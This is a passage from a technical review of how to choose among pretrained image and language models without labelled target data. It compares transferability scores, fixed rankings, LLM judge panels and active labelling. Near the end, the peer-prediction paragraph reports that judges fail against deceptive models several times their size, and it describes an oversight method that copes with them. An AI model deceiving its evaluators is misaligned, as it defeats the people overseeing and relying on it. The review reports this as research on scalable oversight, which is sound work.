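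The next table gives average weighted tau, calculated from the results for individual targets. Its first two columns cover only the five shared targets.

| Score | Common benchmark, 5 targets | Sorkhei pool, same 5 | Sorkhei pool, all 12 | Lowest of the 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-LEEP | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.26 |
| Nearest neighbours | | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| ETran | | 0.64 | 0.51 | −0.17 |
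| GBC | −0.01 | 0.49 | 0.49 | −0.05 |
| PARC | | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.01 |
| NCE | | 0.54 | 0.45 | −0.66 |
| LogME | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.37 | −0.26 |
| LEEP | | 0.27 | 0.26 | −0.36 |
| SFDA | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.21 | −0.37 |
| TransRate | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.15 | −0.11 |
| H-score | 0.54 | 0.13 | 0.10 | −0.21 |

H-score, SFDA and LogME do much worse in the second pool, as the sceptics would predict. But N-LEEP does slightly better and GBC much better, so large networks can't have inflated the results of every score. The pools differ in architecture as well as in their range of model sizes. The common benchmark has no transformers, which may explain part of the change in either direction.

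PARC averaged a moderate 0.46, ranging from 0.01 on Aircraft to 0.81 on CIFAR-100. NCE had almost the same average but a far wider range, from −0.66 on aerial photographs, for which ImageNet has few suitable classes, to 0.90 on CIFAR-100. Sorkhei and colleagues argue for the nearest-neighbour score, which uses labelled target images and had the highest minimum. They don't compare the scores with a fixed ranking, so it remains unclear which would beat one, even in this better pool.

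### What a difference in score is worth

The sceptics' third complaint is that the size of a score difference means little. Across all pairs of networks, Singh and colleagues correlated the difference in score with the difference in accuracy, and found a weak correlation for nearly all the scores.

If each pair counts in both directions, this test's correlation equals the ordinary Pearson correlation between score and accuracy, which Bolya and colleagues had already used for PARC. The finding therefore means that the points in a plot of accuracy against score don't lie close to a straight line. SFDA did comparatively well. Differences in LogME scores were meaningful for the best networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Food, but on Aircraft, networks with higher N-LEEP scores tended to be less accurate.

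### Where a fixed choice fails

A fixed ranking works well when one network is best at nearly everything. Public collections also contain specialist networks, and Renggli and colleagues tested what happens when the candidates include them. They used the usual fixed rule, which is to choose the checkpoint with the highest ImageNet accuracy or, if that is unknown, the one trained on the most data. Near ties go to the larger network.

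The 46 checkpoints included 15 networks of different architectures trained to classify ImageNet and 16 ResNet-50s trained on all or part of a large private photo collection. Some of these ResNet-50s specialized in particular subjects because of their training data. The 19 tasks ranged from identifying flowers and pets to interpreting medical images and estimating distances in artificial scenes.

The rule often failed in two smaller pools, one with only the 16 experts and the other with all checkpoints no larger than a ResNet-50. On about 30 per cent of the tasks, the best checkpoint would have made more than a quarter fewer errors than the rule's choice. A fixed rule makes the same choice for every task, so it can't pick the flower expert for flowers and the pet expert for pets.

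Renggli and colleagues compared this rule with training a new final layer on each checkpoint's features and choosing the checkpoint with the highest accuracy. Training new layers worked better on almost every task when choosing among the experts, and the two methods did about equally well across all 46 checkpoints. Among the 15 ImageNet networks, methods that used the target data did rather poorly, while ImageNet accuracy was a good guide.

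That last pool is much like the common benchmark, since all its networks learned from the same photographs and differ mainly in architecture. This explains much of the apparent conflict between the studies, because a fixed ranking is hard to beat when the candidates share training data, and scores can help more when they don't. But in the comparisons by Huang and colleagues, NCE and LEEP were weak when the candidates had learned from different data.

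Renggli and colleagues recommend fine-tuning both the fixed rule's choice and the best candidates from the final-layer test. Among all 46 checkpoints, this found the best one more often than ranking them by average fine-tuned accuracy over all 19 tasks. That ranking, like the one by Singh and colleagues, has the advantage of hindsight, so it is a demanding baseline. The ecologist could apply the same idea without labels by keeping both the strongest general network and any checkpoint trained on camera-trap photographs, but she would need labels to choose between them.

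### Earlier evidence that the winner changes

Researchers knew that the scores' results were unstable well before Singh and colleagues tested their fixed ranking. In 2022, published comparisons contradicted one another. LogME beat LEEP in one paper and lost to it in another. To find out why, Agostinelli and colleagues ran about 715,000 comparisons of five scores: H-score, LEEP, N-LEEP, LogME and GBC.

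About 297,000 comparisons covered semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel. The networks all had the same architecture, but each was trained on one of 17 datasets. The other 418,000 or so comparisons covered image classification, with 19 ImageNet architectures and nine target datasets. In both cases, the study varied the target dataset, the pool of candidates and the measure of success, which was Pearson correlation, Kendall's tau, weighted tau or the relative accuracy of the top choice.

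For each pair of comparisons that differed in only one of these respects, Agostinelli and colleagues ranked the five scores in each comparison and calculated Kendall's tau between the two rankings. An average tau of 1 means the change never affected the ranking, and 0 means the two rankings were unrelated.

| What changed | Segmentation | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Target dataset | 0.23 | 0.62 |
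| Measure of success | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Pool of candidates | 0.60 | 0.80 |

The target dataset mattered most, so in segmentation, a score's success on one dataset did little to predict whether it would beat other scores on the next.

The candidate pool seems to matter least, but partly because the pools differed so little. Each segmentation pool contained 11 of the same 16 candidates, so any two shared at least six. Each classification pool contained 14 of 19, so any two shared at least nine. Changing the target replaced the whole dataset. Comparing the common benchmark with the pool used by Sorkhei and colleagues suggests that a completely different pool can have a large effect.

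The number of comparisons also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The comparisons all reuse results from 272 fine-tuned segmentation networks and 171 architecture-target pairings, covering 26 target datasets in total. Another 100,000 combinations of the same results would reveal little about a new dataset.

No score was best throughout. LogME won 56 per cent of the segmentation comparisons and N-LEEP only 4 per cent, but in classification N-LEEP won 73 per cent and LogME 17 per cent. Changing the measure of success could reverse the classification result. When each score was judged by the accuracy of the model it ranked first, which is what the ecologist cares about, LogME won 53 per cent of the time and N-LEEP 30 per cent.

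Agostinelli and colleagues tested a trivial rule only once, when ranking target datasets for a single network. They made the targets by drawing between 2 and 100 per cent of the classes from four larger datasets, and the rule ranked them by number of classes. This class count had an average weighted tau of 0.866, close to LEEP's 0.876 and far above LogME's −0.781. When every target had the same number of classes, LEEP fell to 0.424 and LogME rose to 0.462. Like a fixed ranking of networks, the class count ignores the images, and it also matched scores that use them.

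### Ten networks on medical images

Most benchmarks use photographs of everyday objects, which resemble the images in ImageNet. Chaves, Bissoto and colleagues (2023), in *The Performance of Transferability Metrics does not Translate to Medical Tasks*, tested seven scores on brain scans, breast tissue and skin lesions. They trained ten ImageNet networks on each task with 75 combinations of settings, for 2,250 runs in all. The table gives Kendall's tau between five of the seven scores and balanced accuracy.

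| Task | H-score | NCE | LEEP | N-LEEP | LogME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumours | 0.270 | −0.180 | 0.090 | 0.494 | 0.584 |
| Breast tissue | 0.600 | −0.156 | 0.200 | −0.244 | 0.378 |
| Skin lesions | −0.244 | 0.022 | 0.333 | −0.111 | −0.067 |

Each score performs very differently across the three tasks. But with only ten networks, a score unrelated to accuracy would get a tau between about −0.5 and 0.5 in 95 per cent of cases, and only two of the 15 values lie outside this range. The results therefore give little reason to trust the scores on medical images, and they are too noisy to show which score is worst or whether the differences between tasks are real.

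A fixed ranking did no better than the scores on medical tasks. Chaves and colleagues found that ImageNet accuracy predicted fine-tuned accuracy well on everyday photographs but not on these tasks. So a fixed ranking that works on the common benchmark may not work on images that look very different from ImageNet's.

They also tested whether having few classes explained the failure by merging the 37 breeds in Pets into two classes, cats and dogs, and recalculating the scores. The correlations fell but stayed high, so having few classes can't be the main reason.

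A second experiment seems much more favourable to NCE. After fine-tuning the networks, Chaves and colleagues used labelled images from a different source to compute the scores, then compared them with accuracy on the same images. NCE's tau was 0.911 for skin lesions and 0.778 for breast tissue, though only 0.156 for brain tumours. The two high correlations don't help a person choose a checkpoint before paying for labels. The fine-tuned networks were already trained to predict the target classes, so anyone with the labels could have measured accuracy directly.

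### Small samples and changing reference rankings

Claßen and colleagues tested PARC, LEEP, N-LEEP, H-score, LogME, SFDA and NCTI, a score based on how features cluster late in training. They used eight medical targets, including blood cells, chest X-rays and CT scans of organs. For each target, they ranked 12 ResNet-18 checkpoints, one trained on ImageNet and 11 on other medical datasets.

To measure how much the scores depend on the sample, they drew subsets containing 5, 10, 25, 50 and 75 per cent of each target's training images. They kept the class proportions the same and repeated the sampling with five random seeds. A reliable score should give similar rankings across the five samples of each size.

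The rankings varied most in small samples. The breast ultrasound dataset has 546 training images, so its 5 per cent subsets contain about 27. On these subsets, LogME ranked the checkpoint trained on blood cells first for four seeds and last for the fifth, while LEEP ranked it last every time. LEEP was the most consistent score on small datasets, though its rankings weren't necessarily correct, and it still placed one of the organ checkpoints anywhere from first to fifth. H-score was the least stable of the seven scores. SFDA sometimes gave every checkpoint the same value, so it couldn't rank them.

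Claßen and colleagues then tuned and ranked every checkpoint twice, once for accuracy and once for AUROC. On breast ultrasound, the checkpoint trained on colon tissue came second by accuracy and eleventh by AUROC, and the ImageNet checkpoint fell from first to sixth. But four checkpoints tied for second by accuracy, and the test set has only 156 images, so one image changes accuracy by 0.6 points. On blood cells, every checkpoint had an AUROC above 0.99, so ranking them by AUROC has little practical meaning.

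The reference rankings also depended on the training sample. The blood-cell checkpoint ranked third by AUROC for breast ultrasound after fine-tuning on all the images, but sixth and tenth on two different 5 per cent samples. No score can match every reference ranking if fine-tuning produces a different order each time.

All seven scores, including PARC and LEEP, agreed poorly with fine-tuned performance on all eight targets. Agreement stayed low when the scores were computed on the full training set and when performance was measured by accuracy instead of AUROC, so neither small samples nor the choice of AUROC can fully explain it. On the one medical target used by Sorkhei and colleagues, photographs of retinas, PARC's weighted tau was 0.31 and SFDA's was 0.80. However, that test compared architectures that were all pretrained on ImageNet.

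Claßen and colleagues attribute the low agreement to the images being medical. Their experiment can't establish this, because it has no everyday photographs for comparison and its candidate models differ only in their source data. The low agreement may instead come from the variety of source datasets, as with NCE and LEEP on everyday photographs.

### Always choosing ImageNet

The accuracies that Claßen and colleagues list can also be used to test the fixed rule of always choosing the ImageNet checkpoint. This rule doesn't rely on hindsight, because ImageNet was already a common choice for medical work and has by far the most training images of the candidates. The candidates all have the same architecture, so they don't differ in model size. The table gives the average oracle gap over the eight targets, calculated from the published accuracies.

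| Training images | Targets where ImageNet was best | Gap, always ImageNet | Gap, random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4 of 8 | 2.3 points | 4.7 points |
| 5 per cent, first sample | 6 of 8 | 1.0 points | 8.1 points |
| 5 per cent, second sample | 5 of 8 | 1.1 points | 6.8 points |

Choosing well matters most when there is little training data, and in that case the fixed rule's choice is only about one point less accurate than the best checkpoint. Part of that gap is noise, because the highest of 12 measured accuracies is partly due to luck. The rule is less reliable when all the training data is used. On one set of CT scans, the ImageNet checkpoint ranked tenth with 81.0 per cent accuracy, while the best checkpoint reached 89.7 per cent.

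The paper reports rank correlations for the seven scores but no oracle gaps, so they can't be compared directly with the rule "always use ImageNet". A score can rank the whole pool badly and still put a good model first, as LEEP did in the PARC benchmark. But a new score for choosing among medical checkpoints should at least beat that rule, and this comparison doesn't show that any of the seven would.

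None of these methods addresses whether to use a pretrained checkpoint at all. On the three organ CT datasets, networks trained only on the target images did slightly better than every fine-tuned checkpoint, although the training set-ups were not identical.

Sorkhei and colleagues measured the benefit of pretraining as the gain in accuracy over a network that starts from random weights, divided by the pretrained network's accuracy. When they compared the scores against this gain, PARC's average weighted tau over the 12 targets was 0.41, close to its earlier 0.46, but NCE's fell from 0.45 to −0.47. Part of that fall may come from applying the same formula to the scores. NCE is never positive, so dividing by it can reverse the order. The ecologist has already decided to use one of her checkpoints, so final accuracy matters more to her than the gain.

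### Which criticisms apply to label-free scores

The criticism of the common benchmark applies to two scores that need no target labels. ETran's energy score had an average weighted tau of 0.475 on 11 ImageNet networks, and Singh and colleagues list ETran among the papers that use this benchmark. The weight-movement score by Kazemi and colleagues reached 0.458 on a very similar set of networks. Neither paper compared its score with a fixed ranking. Their targets only partly overlap with those in the fixed-ranking test, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. Still, there is no evidence that either score would beat a ranking by ImageNet accuracy.

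For scores that predict direct accuracy, such as confidence and the nuclear norm, the natural fixed ranking to compare against is accuracy on the source data. The 12 scores in Deng and colleagues' table don't include plain source accuracy. When Musgrave and colleagues tested adapted checkpoints, source accuracy beat every label-free validator on one group of transfers and did badly on another.

Earlier results allow a rough comparison on two datasets. Baek and colleagues found that source accuracy explained 26 per cent of the variation in target accuracy on tumour slides, a correlation of about 0.51. The nuclear norm score had a correlation of 0.77 on those slides. On camera-trap photographs, source accuracy explained 74 per cent, a correlation of about 0.86, compared with 0.88 for the nuclear norm and 0.91 for plain confidence. The studies used different networks and different kinds of correlation,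 but the figures suggest that label-free scores improve on source accuracy a lot when it is a poor guide, and very little on the kind of photographs the ecologist has. She may also be unable to rank her checkpoints by source accuracy, because they come from different sources and their source accuracies may not be comparable.

Sampling is probably a smaller problem for her. Unlabelled photographs cost nothing extra, so she can compute a label-free score on all ten thousand instead of a few hundred. But there seems to be no published test of these scores on repeated samples like those Claßen and colleagues drew. Such a test should also vary the class proportions, which they held constant, because the nuclear norm score is sensitive to them.

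It also seems that no one has ranked the same checkpoints by several accuracy measures to see how much the choice of measure affects the assessment of a label-free score. This could matter for camera traps, where a checkpoint can have high overall accuracy because it recognises common animals such as deer, but still miss most of the rare species.

Differences in some label-free scores are easier to interpret than differences in others. ATC and DoC estimate accuracy itself, so a five-point difference between two models is an estimated five-point difference in accuracy, though the estimate may be wrong. A difference of 0.05 in the nuclear norm score can't be converted into a difference in accuracy without labelled data.

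## Do the findings carry over to language models?

Most of the evidence so far concerns models that classify images. A language model instead writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Suppose the ecologist also has ten thousand field notes and wants to use a language model to identify the animal each one describes. She has many models to choose from and no correct answers to test them with.

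### Label-based scores for text encoders

The older scores work almost unchanged on encoders, which are language models that turn a text into features instead of writing a reply. *How to Determine the Most Powerful Pre-trained Language Model* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested them on six encoders and eight tasks, such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. With true labels for every score, PARC's average Spearman correlation with fine-tuned performance was 0.67, compared with 0.62 for LogME, 0.41 for nearest neighbours and 0.03 for TransRate.

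Three of the six encoders were smaller copies trained to imitate the other three. A score could therefore do fairly well just by ranking each original above its copy, and the comparison includes no fixed ranking as a baseline to check this. Jun Bai and colleagues also explain that these scores don't extend easily to models that generate text, because outputs vary in length and one input can have many valid outputs.

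### What changes when the output is text

NCE and the nuclear norm score need a fixed list of classes. A language model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, but tokens don't correspond one-to-one with answers. "Fox", "a red fox" and "Vulpes vulpes" could all be correct for the same field note. If a model divides its probability among them, its output looks uncertain even when nearly all the probability is on the same animal.

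Further training changes confidence too. Developers often release one version of a model tuned to answer directly and another tuned to reason at length. The confidence they assign to each token can differ without a matching difference in accuracy.

Three measures of confidence are in common use:

- Mean log-probability is the average, over the tokens of a text, of log p(token | everything before it).
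- Token entropy is the entropy of the model's prediction at one position, taken over the whole vocabulary. People either average it over an answer or add it up.
- Perplexity is e raised to the power of minus the mean log-probability. A perplexity of 2 corresponds to an even choice between two tokens at every step.

If the model wrote the text itself, all three measure its confidence, and as with classifiers, a model can be confident and wrong. On text that a person wrote, perplexity measures how well the model predicts the real next token, so it is a true cross-entropy. Pretraining loss needs no annotation because the text supplies its own labels. But those labels are next words, and the ecologist needs a model that predicts animal labels.

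Comparisons between models are also sensitive to length and to tokenisation, the way a model splits text into tokens. Suppose three models each give the fox a probability of 0.5 for the same field note. Model A outputs "fox" as one token. Model B outputs it as two tokens, "f" and "ox", and gives "ox" a probability of 1 after "f". Model C outputs "It is a fox".

| Model | Token probabilities | Total log-probability | Mean log-probability | Perplexity |
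|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | −0.69 | −0.69 | 2.00 |
| B | 0.5, 1 | −0.69 | −0.35 | 1.41 |
| C | 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 | −1.13 | −0.28 | 1.33 |

C ranks last by the total and first by the mean, although all three models have learned the same amount about the animal. B beats A on the mean only because B's vocabulary splits the word. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (Kim, Chung and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason to avoid cross-entropy per token when comparing texts.

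One remedy is to divide by the number of bytes in the text instead of the number of tokens. A and B then tie at 0.33 bits per byte, but C still looks more confident, at 0.15, because its text contains more easy words. Bits per byte is therefore a fair comparison only when every model scores the same text, rather than text it generated itself.

Multiple-choice questions avoid most of these problems because they have a fixed list of options. The usual test appends each option to the question in turn and picks the one with the lowest loss. Much of the research below uses such questions, so it is weaker evidence about open-ended text generation.

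### NEX and merged versions of one model

*NEX* ranks variants of a reasoning model by the activity of their neurons while they solve 100 maths problems. It doesn't use the answers:

1. Let the variant write a step-by-step solution to each problem. Record the 2,000 most active neurons at each token, and cut the solution into blocks of 32 tokens.
2. In each block, count the neurons that were not active earlier in the solution. Stretches with many new neurons count as exploration, and stretches with few as exploitation. A statistical model that discourages rapid switching sets the boundaries.
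3. For each stretch of exploration, measure how much of the activity in the next stretch of exploitation comes from the neurons it introduced. Credit those neurons if this reuse is above the solution's median and the rate of new neurons has dropped. Otherwise, count it against them. Ignore weak exploration.
4. Turn the credits and debits into a weight w between −1 and 1 for each neuron.
5. With b as a neuron's total activity in a solution, compute Σ b × max(w, 0) / Σ b × |w|, and average this over the solutions.

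If one neuron has an activity of 6 and a weight of 0.5, and another has an activity of 2 and a weight of −0.5, the score is 3/4, or 0.75.

NEX uses weights because more exploration isn't always better. Among 19 versions of a four-billion-parameter model, accuracy was highest at about 11.6 stretches of exploration per solution and lower with fewer or more. Accuracy also rose and then fell as entropy increased, so neither quantity alone can rank models across the whole range. NEX is meant to separate exploration that the model later uses from exploration that it abandons.

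The main test paired each of four series of Alibaba's Qwen3 models with each of five benchmarks of hard maths and science questions, for 20 pairs in total. Each series had about 20 candidates, made by blending the weights of a direct-answer version and a long-reasoning version of the same model. Hit@3 usually means the share of cases in which the best candidate is among a score's top three.

| Score | Mean Pearson correlation | Average oracle gap | Hit@3 |
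|---|---|---|---|
| NEX | 0.778 | 2.67 points | 35% |
| Summed token entropy | 0.748 | 6.22 points | 10% |
| Solution length | 0.743 | 6.22 points | 10% |
| Mean log-probability | 0.074 | 8.96 points | 0% |

Length and summed entropy had the same oracle gap, probably because longer solutions have more tokens to add up. Mean log-probability, which averages over length, was almost unrelated to accuracy. NEX had only a slightly higher correlation with accuracy than length did, but its oracle gap was less than half as large. Ranking the 20 candidates at random would put the best one in the top three 15 per cent of the time, so only NEX did better than chance on Hit@3.

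Results varied between series. The gap was 0.90 points for the text-only series and 5.70 for the smallest series that also handles images. In the largest series, Hit@3 was zero on all five benchmarks. Some of this variation is noise. Two of the benchmarks come from AIME, an American competition with only 30 problems a year, so one problem is worth 3.3 points.

The bigger limitation is the choice of candidates. All the variants in a series lie between the same two models, and accuracy tends to change smoothly from one end to the other. A fixed rule, such as always taking an even blend, might do well too, but the comparison doesn't include one. The comparison also never ranks a Qwen model against a model from another family, and *NEX* states that the scores are most meaningful within one series. The method needs access to a model's neurons, so it can't score models offered only as an online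 service.

### Does lower perplexity predict better fine-tuning?

Larger models usually have lower perplexity and do better after fine-tuning, so perplexity looks like a good score when size varies. Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, tested whether it still works when size is constant. They made 50 variants of a one-billion-parameter model by training it on 100 billion more tokens, varying the training objective, data mixture and data filtering. They fine-tuned every variant on three kinds of task and counted in how many of the 1,225 pairs each score correctly predicted the better model.

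| Score | Needs labelled examples | Commonsense questions | Questions with retrieved documents | Questions from memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | no | 33% | 38% | 35% |
| Gap-filling perplexity | no | 70% | 62% | 61% |
| Few-shot accuracy on the retrieval tasks | yes | 70% | 77% | 70% |

Ordinary perplexity did worse than chance. Picking the model with the *higher* perplexity would have been right 62 to 67 per cent of the time. Gap-filling perplexity, which measures how well a model restores missing stretches of text, was the only label-free score that helped. Few-shot accuracy is measured by showing a model up to five solved examples in the prompt and testing it without further training. Zeng and colleagues class it as unsupervised, but scoring the answers still requires labels.

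The mix of training objectives probably explains much of the failure. Some variants were trained to predict the next token, which is what ordinary perplexity measures, while others were trained to fill in missing text, which tends to help fine-tuning. Most released language models are trained to predict the next token, so a reversal this strong may be rare among them.

A classifier trained to combine five scores picked the better variant in 73 to 75 per cent of pairs. It was right for about 90 per cent of the pairs that differed most after fine-tuning and close to 50 per cent of those that differed least, so most of its mistakes were between variants that performed similarly. A user would still have had to fine-tune the classifier's seven or eight top-ranked variants to be sure of including the best one.

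Pretraining loss is more useful when the training recipe barely changes. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) trained models of three sizes with different batch sizes, the number of examples a model processes before each update. Validation loss and benchmark results mostly agreed that the best batch size was near 64. Accuracy on single tasks fluctuated between checkpoints, so the loss may have been the steadier guide there. The models were not fine-tuned before testing.

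Changing the training text weakens the link between loss and accuracy, because a low loss on general text doesn't guarantee a good match with the target. Jeonghoon Kim and colleagues trained models from scratch with the same recipe on different collections of web text. They then compared each collection's word frequencies with those of a benchmark, which doesn't require running the models. Among their largest models, those trained on collections with a closer match were more accurate on all eight benchmarks in the main comparison. The ecologist could try this with her field notes, but only for models whose training text is public. The experiment also doesn't cover models that differ in recipe as well as training text.

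In chemistry, *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) found that pretraining loss kept falling as models, data and computation grew, while results on the target tasks varied widely. It recommends testing candidates on a small labelled set from the target task. The ecologist has to choose between unrelated models from different developers, and none of these experiments compares the perplexity of such models.

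### Inferring reliability from agreement

Agreement is easier to use across families, since it needs only the answers. Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026), in *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, tried it on nine models from several families, none with more than three billion weights. The 1,560 questions were school maths problems and multiple-choice questions, so a program could tell whether two answers matched. The method estimates one reliability for each model:

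1. Start with a guess at every model's reliability.
2. For each question, use the reliabilities to calculate how probable it is that each proposed answer is correct.
3. Set each model's reliability to the average probability of the answers it gave.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

Each model then votes with weight log(r × m / (1 − r)), where r is its reliability and m is the number of rival answers. With four proposed answers, m is 3. A model with a reliability of 0.75 gets a weight of 2.20 and one with 0.4 gets 0.69, so one model of the first kind outvotes three of the second.

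| Method | One answer per model | Eight sampled answers per model |
|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 63.0% | 71.4% |
| Weights from agreement | 72.3% | 76.9% |
| Weights from labels | 73.0% | 76.2% |

Weights inferred from agreement were about as useful as weights fitted to true labels. This is encouraging but indirect evidence that agreement can rank models, because the table shows the accuracy of the combined answer, not whether the nine reliabilities were in the right order. The best single model was right 75.0 per cent of the time, 12 points more than the plain majority. Some vision methods choose the model that agrees most often with the majority, but here that would mean judging models against answers that are wrong on 37 per cent of the questions.

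Models' mistakes are correlated, but the calculation assumes they are independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time across 349 models on one leaderboard, compared with 13 per cent for random guessing. Across 71 models on another leaderboard, the figure was 60 per cent, compared with 33 for guessing. Models from the same company shared more mistakes, but so did accurate models from different companies. The mistakes in a pool of strong models are therefore less varied than the number of developers suggests.

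### Letting models judge one another

Free-form answers rarely match word for word, so another language model has to judge them. The simplest method treats the judge's own answers as correct. Elliot Kim and colleagues found that this method overrates models less accurate than the judge, especially those from the same company, and underrates more accurate ones. As with pseudo-labels from an outside model, an exact copy of the judge would score higher than a model that is always right.

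Apartsin and Aperstein (2026), in *CoEval*, instead have models write new questions for a described task, answer them and grade the answers as a panel. The method gives more weight to judges that agree with the rest of the panel and to questions on which the candidates' scores differ. As a check, the paper ranks 13 models on science questions with known answers. The Spearman correlation with true accuracy was 0.88 for a plain average of the judges' scores and 0.95 with both kinds of weight.

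That is the best direct result for ranking across families without labels. But the candidates ranged from GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, down to a Llama model with one billion weights, and almost any sensible method can tell those apart. The reported comparison is only between different ways of averaging the judges, so it doesn't show whether the panel beats a ranking by size or by a public leaderboard. Apartsin and Aperstein argue against such fixed rankings because three different models came first across four new domains. However, the panel chose those winners without true answers to confirm them.

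The evidence is much weaker for summaries, where many wordings are acceptable. The panel's scores correlated at only 0.227 with an automatic measure of similarity to a reference summary, about the same as a single GPT-4o judge's scores (0.259). The automatic measure is crude, which may partly explain the low correlation. But judges also disagree with one another. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) had four open-weight models rate the same answers without references. Their agreement was 0.235 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

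Giving the judges different weights helps if some are merely noisy. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, assume that the probability of judge k preferring model i to model j is

1 / (1 + exp(−γ_k (s_i − s_j))),

where s is a model's quality and γ_k is how sharply the judge distinguishes quality. If two models differ by 1, a judge with γ = 2 prefers the better one 88 per cent of the time, and a judge with γ = 0.1 only 52 per cent. The method estimates every s and γ together from the judges' choices. In simulations, treating all judges as equal gave biased qualities, and more data made the margins of error narrower without removing the bias.

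No weighting can correct an error that most judges share. In Apartsin and Aperstein's test, adding six judges that answered at random did no harm, because they agreed with no other judge. When five judges with a common error were combined with four good ones, the five received all the weight and the ranking was reversed. *League of LLMs* (2025) reports a consistency of 70.7 per cent for the top half of its mutual rankings, but this does not rule out a shared error, because judges with a common bias would also be consistent.

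In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) score models without asking for a verdict on their answers. They show a small "expert" model one model's answer and measure how much better the expert then predicts another model's answer. If the probability the expert gives the second answer rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the first model scores log 3, or 1.10. The idea is that someone who understands a problem can often guess where others will go wrong, but someone who doesn't understand it can't guess the right solution.

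Peer prediction worked best where ordinary judging failed. Judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size difference was more than a hundredfold. Qiu and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, models get the highest expected score by answering honestly. However, an honest model can still be wrong, and if most models in the pool share the same error, repeating it also helps to predict the others' answers.

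## Would a few labels do better?

The ecologist has no labels, but she can make some. If she needs ten seconds to name the animal in a photograph, she can label 300 photographs in 50 minutes. She might learn more about which model to choose from an hour of labelling than from any label-free score.

### How many labels separate two checkpoints

Suppose checkpoint A is right and B wrong on 12.5 per cent of her photographs, and B is right and A wrong on 7.5 per cent. Exactly one of them is right on 20 per cent, and A is 5 points more accurate. She labels n random photographs and records 1 when only A is right, −1 when only B is right and 0 otherwise. The average of these numbers estimates the gap. Their variance is 0.20 − 0.05², or 0.1975, so the standard error is √(0.1975/n). The gap equals 1.96 standard errors when

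n = 1.96² × 0.1975 / 0.05² ≈ 300.

With 300 labels, she would pick A about 97.5 per cent of the time. With 50 labels and a coin toss to break ties, she would pick it about 79 per cent of the time. Testing both checkpoints on the same photographs reduces the number of labels she needs. If A is 85 per cent accurate and B 80 per cent, and she tested each on its own random set, she would need about 440 labels for each to pick A 97.5 per cent of the time.

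Only the photographs on which the two checkpoints disagree affect which one is more accurate. She can find these without labelling anything, and she doesn't need to label the rest. The table assumes that one checkpoint is always right when they disagree. With more than two species, both can be wrong, and labelling those photographs doesn't help her choose.

| Accuracy gap | Labels on random photographs | Labels on disagreements only |
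|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 70 | 12 |
| 5 points | 300 | 60 |
| 2 points | 1,900 | 380 |
| 1 point | 7,700 | 1,500 |

These figures apply if her photographs are a sample from an endless supply. If she only cares about the ten thousand she has, the numbers in the last row fall to about 4,300 and 870. Halving the accuracy gap roughly quadruples the number of labels she needs, but it also halves the accuracy she loses by choosing wrongly. With twenty checkpoints, some weaker one is more likely to do well by luck, although the worst can be ruled out quickly.

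The ecologist can safely skip the photographs on which the models agree only if she cares about plain accuracy. In *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, Kuboyama (2026) compared groups of four or eight small classifiers in 108 settings. The classifiers disagreed on 21 per cent of the examples on average. Labelling only those examples was enough to identify the most accurate classifier in every setting, but it was not enough to identify the best one in any setting when the measure also rewarded a classifier for being unsure about its mistakes. That measure would suit the ecologist if she planned to accept the confident predictions and check the rest by hand. The photographs on which the models agree also matter for accuracy averaged over species, because they help determine how many badgers there are and so how much each mistake about a badger counts.

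### Letting the labels choose the next photograph

Active model selection uses the labels collected so far to decide which example a person should label next. *Online Active Model Selection for Pre-trained Classifiers* (Karimi, Gürel and colleagues, 2020) introduces Model Picker, which handles examples that arrive one at a time. It gives each checkpoint a weight that falls as the checkpoint makes mistakes. If checkpoints with 60 per cent of the weight predict "deer" and the others predict "fox", Model Picker requests a label with probability 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. It uses a minimum probability instead if that is higher, and this minimum shrinks over time. When all the checkpoints agree, it requests no label. On ImageNet, Model Picker needed 13 per cent of the labels to identify the best of 102 models with 90 per cent confidence.

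The ecologist already has all her photographs, so she can search the whole set for the most useful one. Okanovic, Kirsch and colleagues (2024), in *All models are wrong, some are useful*, do this with a method called Model Selector:

1. Give every checkpoint the same probability of being the best.
2. For each unlabelled photograph, work out how these probabilities would change under each possible label. Pick the photograph whose label should leave the least uncertainty, measured by entropy.
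3. Ask a person for the label. Multiply the probability of each checkpoint that was right by 1 − ε and of each that was wrong by ε, then rescale the probabilities to add up to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the budget runs out. Keep the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on the labelled photographs.

In theory, ε is the error rate of the best checkpoint. But if ε is 0.1, a single label multiplies the probability of a checkpoint that got it right by nine, relative to one that got it wrong, and the method settles on a checkpoint too early. Okanovic and colleagues got better results with values between 0.36 and 0.50. At 0.45, the factor is only 1.22. They choose ε without labels, through trial runs of the procedure that use the models' votes in place of the true labels.

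The tests of Model Selector covered more than 1,500 models and 16 datasets, grouped into 18 collections. On the most favourable collection, it needed 94 per cent fewer labels than the strongest rival method to find the best model in every one of many simulated trials. When a model within 1 per cent of the best was good enough, the median saving was about 43 per cent, and Model Selector needed more labels than the strongest rival on three collections. At within 5 per cent, it needed more on 11. This is a demanding comparison, because the strongest rival differs from one collection to the next and a user wouldn't know in advance which it was. Still, the large savings come when the goal is to find the very best model, which matters less to the ecologist than avoiding a bad one.

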